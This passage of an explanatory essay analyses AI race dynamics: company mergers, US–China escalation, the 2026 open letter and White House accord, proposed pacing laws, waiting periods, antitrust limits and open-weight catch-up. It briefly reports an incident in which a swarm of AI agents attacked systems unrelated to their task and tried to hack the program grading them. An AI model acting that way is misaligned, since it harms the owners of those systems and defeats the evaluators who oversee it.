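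A dominant company can use its monopoly profits to buy more chips and hire more researchers, so it may build dangerous AI models sooner. It can also lobby for weak rules. Models of competition between AI companies, such as Gan's, mostly show how a merger reduces the incentive to hurry. Vipra and Korinek add that a merger also increases the ability to hurry, and Berg and Ho's estimate for pooled chips suggests the same.

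Vipra and Korinek recommend two policies together. Competition authorities should stop leading companies from shutting out newcomers, for example by selling below cost or controlling the supply of computing power. Regulators should also hold the leading companies to high standards of safety, price and access, as they do with electricity companies. The two policies can work against each other, since large companies can afford the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. As a last resort, Vipra and Korinek would split companies by function, perhaps by barring investors in AI developers from also investing in cloud computing. This would limit a company's power without adding another competitor to the race at the frontier.

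### The Manhattan trap

Supporters of an American project usually assume that the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this for the sake of argument and asks how China would respond if it believed the same. A superintelligence that could disable China's nuclear deterrent would leave China at America's mercy, so Chinese leaders might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, and hope to keep the war limited.

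They think a race would avoid a serious danger of war only under one of three conditions. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have little reason to race. The United States might hide how close it was, but the huge data centres it would need are very hard to conceal. Or China might think it could win, which would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either. If China can steal the technology, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

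If the same assumption is true, two other dangers are worse. An AI that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and it would probably have improved too quickly for anyone to develop reliable controls. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as foreign powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate what those people were doing.

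Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above about 11%. Even very imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

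The low threshold comes from the payoffs they chose. They also describe a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government doesn't. If the government considers the outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. Inspections would change its decision only if they reduced the chance of China building it to below 10%.

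Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who believe winning the race to AGI would be decisive. If, as James Fearon argues, AGI couldn't reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, China has less reason to attack and the United States has less reason to race. The argument also applies to superintelligence built by private American companies. A merger might increase the danger by making the goal obvious and putting more of the work in one place, where a single attack could destroy it.

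### Whether the race moves up a level

A merger would leave fewer competitors inside the United States, but it could intensify the race between countries. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* can be used to compare these effects. In the model, when everyone knows who is ahead, the leader can be only as careful as its most threatening rival allows. That rival might be another American company or China.

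Suppose the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of the next one and 0.4 ahead of China, and enmity is 0.5 between the companies and 1 between the countries. Dividing each lead by the corresponding enmity gives a maximum safety level of 0.2 against the other company and 0.4 against China, so the leader is limited to 0.2. If the two companies merged, only the limit of 0.4 against China would remain.

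| Situation | Lead over China | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 0.4 | 80% |
| Merger, and China doesn't respond | 0.4 | 60% |
| Merger, and pooled chips lengthen the lead | 0.6 | 40% |
| Merger, and China halves the lead | 0.2 | 80% |
| Merger, and China nearly catches up | 0.1 | 90% |

In this example, a merger reduces the danger unless China closes at least half the gap. The case for merging is therefore strongest when American companies are close together and China is far behind. It is weaker if a merger makes the United States and China more hostile to each other. The calculation also leaves out war and the abuse of power by the winner. Polborn's finding that two can be the worst number of competitors is another reason for caution.

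A reader of Forethought's analysis argued that China's reason to steal AI technology or race depends on what American AI can do, whoever owns it. But Davidson thought the decision to merge would itself alarm China, because it would show that the US government considered AGI decisive and wanted to build it first.

The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to the idea that a rival may not speed up just because it learns of such a project. Stalin's spies told him about the Manhattan Project, but he rushed to build a bomb only after Hiroshima. However, the Soviet Union had been fighting for survival for most of that time, and China isn't. Chinese leaders also know how the nuclear race turned out, and American officials have named the proposed project after the Manhattan Project, which began that race.

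A merger could also lead China to race when it otherwise would not have. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing, including that another country is already racing or probably will. An American merger would give China good evidence that this was true of the United States, and a Chinese response would then seem to justify the merger. One reader suggested that a project mainly meant to make AI safe might cause less alarm, but Hadshar thought a project to beat China was much more likely.

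Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme case in which the first AGI project becomes so powerful that it is in effect a world government, or what Bostrom calls a singleton. Countries that expected this would be more likely to steal the technology, neglect safety or attack. The note therefore recommends giving outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. MacAskill's plan does some of this by sharing profits with countries that don't attack members or train large models without permission, and by letting China join, though not as a founder. But outsiders would have to believe that the project would keep its promises even though it could ignore them.

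A project that included both the United States and China would avoid replacing a race between companies with a race between countries. Hadshar and Davidson think the case for it is probably stronger than the case for merging American companies, because the US government can regulate American companies but not Chinese ones. They also think the two countries are very unlikely to agree to it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a global project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful compared with any member country. Like the Baruch Plan, it would also require each side to trust the other with its security. One reader expected spies to pass all the project's findings to secret laboratories in their own countries.

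## The attempt of 2026 to slow AI development together

In 2026, many people inside the American AI companies began asking for a way to slow down together, though the companies didn't merge. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

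The signatories worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better ones. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of the most advanced AI, as Fortune (2026) reported, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz emphasised in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* while endorsing their request. They reasoned that no single company or country can slow AI development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same predicament.

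The US government had already shown that it could hold models back. Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. But these measures restricted who could use finished models, not how fast companies could train new ones.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter and called for a slowdown. Amodei thought the pause proposals of 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked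 computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
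3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis posted that they agreed progress should be slower (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). The head of Microsoft agreed too (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed, and officials in Washington called the whole thing a hoax.

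### The White House accord

Less than three weeks later, President Trump gathered the heads of the companies at the White House. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

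The companies promised four layers of protection: internal controls, a team inside each company to monitor safety, independent audits, and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

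The accord at first had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed that each company would form its monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. Standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The companies will also hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

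### Putting a speed limit into law

By November, people who wanted to pace AI still hadn't agreed on what that meant. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that opponents were attacking proposals nobody had made, while supporters claimed benefits that might never appear. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered an early outline of a law for companies at or near the frontier. It had five parts:

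- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
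- Companies couldn't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei still rejects a general pause, which he considers both impossible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

Members of Congress had their own proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would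 take 18 months to start. A fourth bill, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development altogether.

Most of these steps add checks without limiting speed:

| Step | Does it limit speed? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The employees' letter | No, it requests tools for later use | No formal international effort agreed |
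| The accord and its deadlines | No | Voluntary, with no penalties |
| Evaluators inside companies | No, but they could verify a limit | Voluntary |
| Blocking models that fail tests | Only for those models | Proposed |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | Yes | Proposed |
| Capability thresholds | Yes, until safety catches up | Proposed |
| Limits on capability growth in the SAFE AI Act | Yes | Discussion draft |
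| Anthropic's own 14-day wait and training delay | Yes, for one company | In effect |

In Gan's model, too, the accord leaves the companies racing.

Legislation may have a better chance in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may respond coldly. Trump could also veto a bill.

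### How much time a waiting period buys

A waiting period sets a company back by less than the length of the wait. Suppose the best model already in use makes research three times as fast as people could alone, and a new model would make it four times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does 180 days' worth of ordinary research when it could have done 240. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 15 days. Each wait therefore sets the company back by about 15 days, so eight waits would delay progress by about four months.

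*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, a year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably need to be longer, since the 60-day wait adds less delay per day than the 14-day one.

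How much a 60-day wait would slow development depends on how much better each new model is at research than the last. If one model were a sudden leap, keeping that model out of the laboratory for 60 days would delay development by nearly 60 days. The wait would then slow development most when AI was accelerating most sharply, which is when Amodei wants the limit. Evaluators could also find a reason during the wait to hold the model back for longer.

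### Whether it helped that there were so few companies

Four rivals could endorse Amodei's essay within hours, and six companies could sign the accord around one table, partly because there were so few leading companies. A hundred equally advanced laboratories could hardly have done the same. The small number also makes it practical to put evaluators inside every leading company.

But the companies found it much easier to agree on checks than on slowing down. Huang rejected the slowdown and then signed the accord for Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies and so has little reason to want them to train less. His signature suggests that the accord required little of anyone who wanted to keep developing AI quickly. On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent.

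The attempt roughly fits the experiments in which pairs of volunteers held back production while groups of four and five didn't. The leading AI companies already seem too numerous for silent restraint, and their leaders have asked for a common rule instead. The small number of companies helped, but so did other circumstances. The Hugging Face incident frightened all of them at once, a president invited them to meet together, and politicians were threatening tougher laws. There is no similar industry with twenty leading companies to compare them with.

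The guest list also made the group look smaller than it was. On 4 August, the White House had discussed a voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials kept the text private and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it. A few companies can agree more easily if the others have no say, but the others may then have less reason to comply.

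### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Even companies that trusted each other might break the law by agreeing to slow down. American antitrust law forbids competitors to restrict output together, because customers then pay more or get less. If five laboratories promised to postpone their next models for safety, the agreement could look much like a cartel, because customers would wait longer for better products while the laboratories saved money on chips.

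Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and it wasn't for the engineers to decide otherwise.

Cooperation is much safer legally when it doesn't restrict anyone's output. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models, for example, carries much less legal risk than agreeing not to start training before a certain date. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what the law allows. Until they do, a cautious lawyer may advise a company against cooperation that is legal.

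Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. The best argument is that antitrust law exists to protect the public, and the public has more to lose from a catastrophe than from waiting a few months for a better model. There is also a precedent in the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under government supervision for national defence.

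An exemption would also remove a check on some of the world's most powerful companies. Executives who meet to decide when to train their next models could easily start discussing prices or wages. They might even agree to do less safety work. In the 1950s, American carmakers began sharing research on reducing exhaust fumes. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using this cooperation to delay pollution controls, since no company had to fear that a rival would introduce them first. The carmakers settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies could similarly agree on a modest amount of safety research, and then none of them would have a reason to do more.

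A law that sets the same limit for every company would avoid most of these problems, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. American law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a rule. If Congress is slow to pass one, a narrow antitrust exemption could let the companies coordinate in the meantime. The exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only the timing of dangerous training, required officials to attend the companies' meetings, and expired after a year or two.

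### The charge that the leaders are protecting themselves

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often by making it harder for newcomers to compete. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

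The suspicion is reasonable. If audits and risk assessments cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% from one that earns $500 million. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published the plan. Investors may have expected the rules to help the company, been reassured that it was managing its risks, or had other reasons to buy.

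Several details of the plan don't fit the charge well. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would burden Anthropic and its closest rivals first. Making the leaders wait would give everyone behind them time to catch up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that following the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued. A company that mainly wanted comfortable rules would probably have asked for the opposite. Still, a small company that reached the frontier would face the full burden of the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders.

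Companies in a race also have an honest reason to want common rules. Professional cyclists asked for a stricter blood limit than the UCI had planned, since no rider could stop using EPO unless the others did too. In the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies likewise can't slow down alone.

A company can support the same law out of self-interest or sincerity, so examining the law is more useful than guessing at motives. An expensive licence for anyone who trains a model of moderate size would do a lot to keep newcomers out, while a limit on how fast the leaders can use new models to build their successors does little to exclude them.

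### The companies outside the agreement

A rule for the leading American companies wouldn't bind the Chinese companies trailing them. It would also do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their developers can't take them back.

Open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months.

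These figures give a rough idea of how long the leaders could slow down before others caught up. If the followers keep advancing at their present speed and the leaders slow to a fraction *v* of that speed, a lead of *L* months disappears after *L*/(1 − *v*) months. With a three-month lead, the followers catch up in three months if the leaders stop completely, in six if they go at half speed, and in a year if they go at three-quarters speed. A milder slowdown makes the lead last longer, but the leaders are always *L* months (here three) behind their original schedule by the time the followers catch up.

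| | Months |
|---|---|
| Delay from a 14-day wait, by Gould and Bostock's estimate | about 1.2 |
| Lead over the best open-weight model (Raschka) | about 3 |
| Delay from a 60-day wait, by the same estimate | about 4 |
| Lead over open-weight models in cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 |
| Lead over China (Amodei) | rarely more than 6 to 12 |
| Extra time that Amodei hoped for in September | 12 to 24 |

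The leaders could therefore wait 14 days without losing their lead by any of these measures, and 60 days by most of them. None of the leads would be long enough for the year or two that Amodei wanted. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

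The arithmetic may be too pessimistic, because followers partly depend on the leaders. DeepSeek caught up with o1 quickly after OpenAI showed that the approach worked. Some developers also train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice known as distillation, and Anthropic has called for a crackdown on doing this at industrial scale. If the leaders stopped producing better models to learn from, the followers would presumably slow down too, and the lead would last longer.

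Raschka's comparison also covers only public models. When a company keeps a new model to itself, the gap between public models shrinks even if the real gap doesn't, so published benchmark scores are a poor guide to how long a company can safely wait, especially during a slowdown.

Tighter controls on chip exports could lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer delay. They could also persuade Chinese leaders that the United States wanted a permanent advantage, which would make the third of Amodei's steps harder. He wants both the controls and negotiations. The two governments have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in November.

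### Signs of an actual slowdown

By early December, Anthropic had provided the clearest evidence that anyone had slowed down after the September essay. In November, the company postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from that month to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

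For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic also no longer uses it for research on more capable models, although it can still use it for safety work. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. More than 100 technical employees are moving from capability research to alignment, security and related work, which may slow the company for longer than the six weeks do.

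In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) asked whether anyone else would do the same. Amodei hopes that competition for recruits will help persuade them. When people choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. That may persuade a rival to publish a risk report, which requires little sacrifice. A six-week delay is a much larger sacrifice when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even its own safety standards are far too low.

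Six weeks is also too short to show up clearly in the pace of the whole industry, and outsiders can't easily tell when a company would otherwise have started training. Evaluators inside the companies could check the dates, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that kind of visibility helps rivals hold back. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments, so the company could extend the delay beyond January or abandon the 14-day wait.
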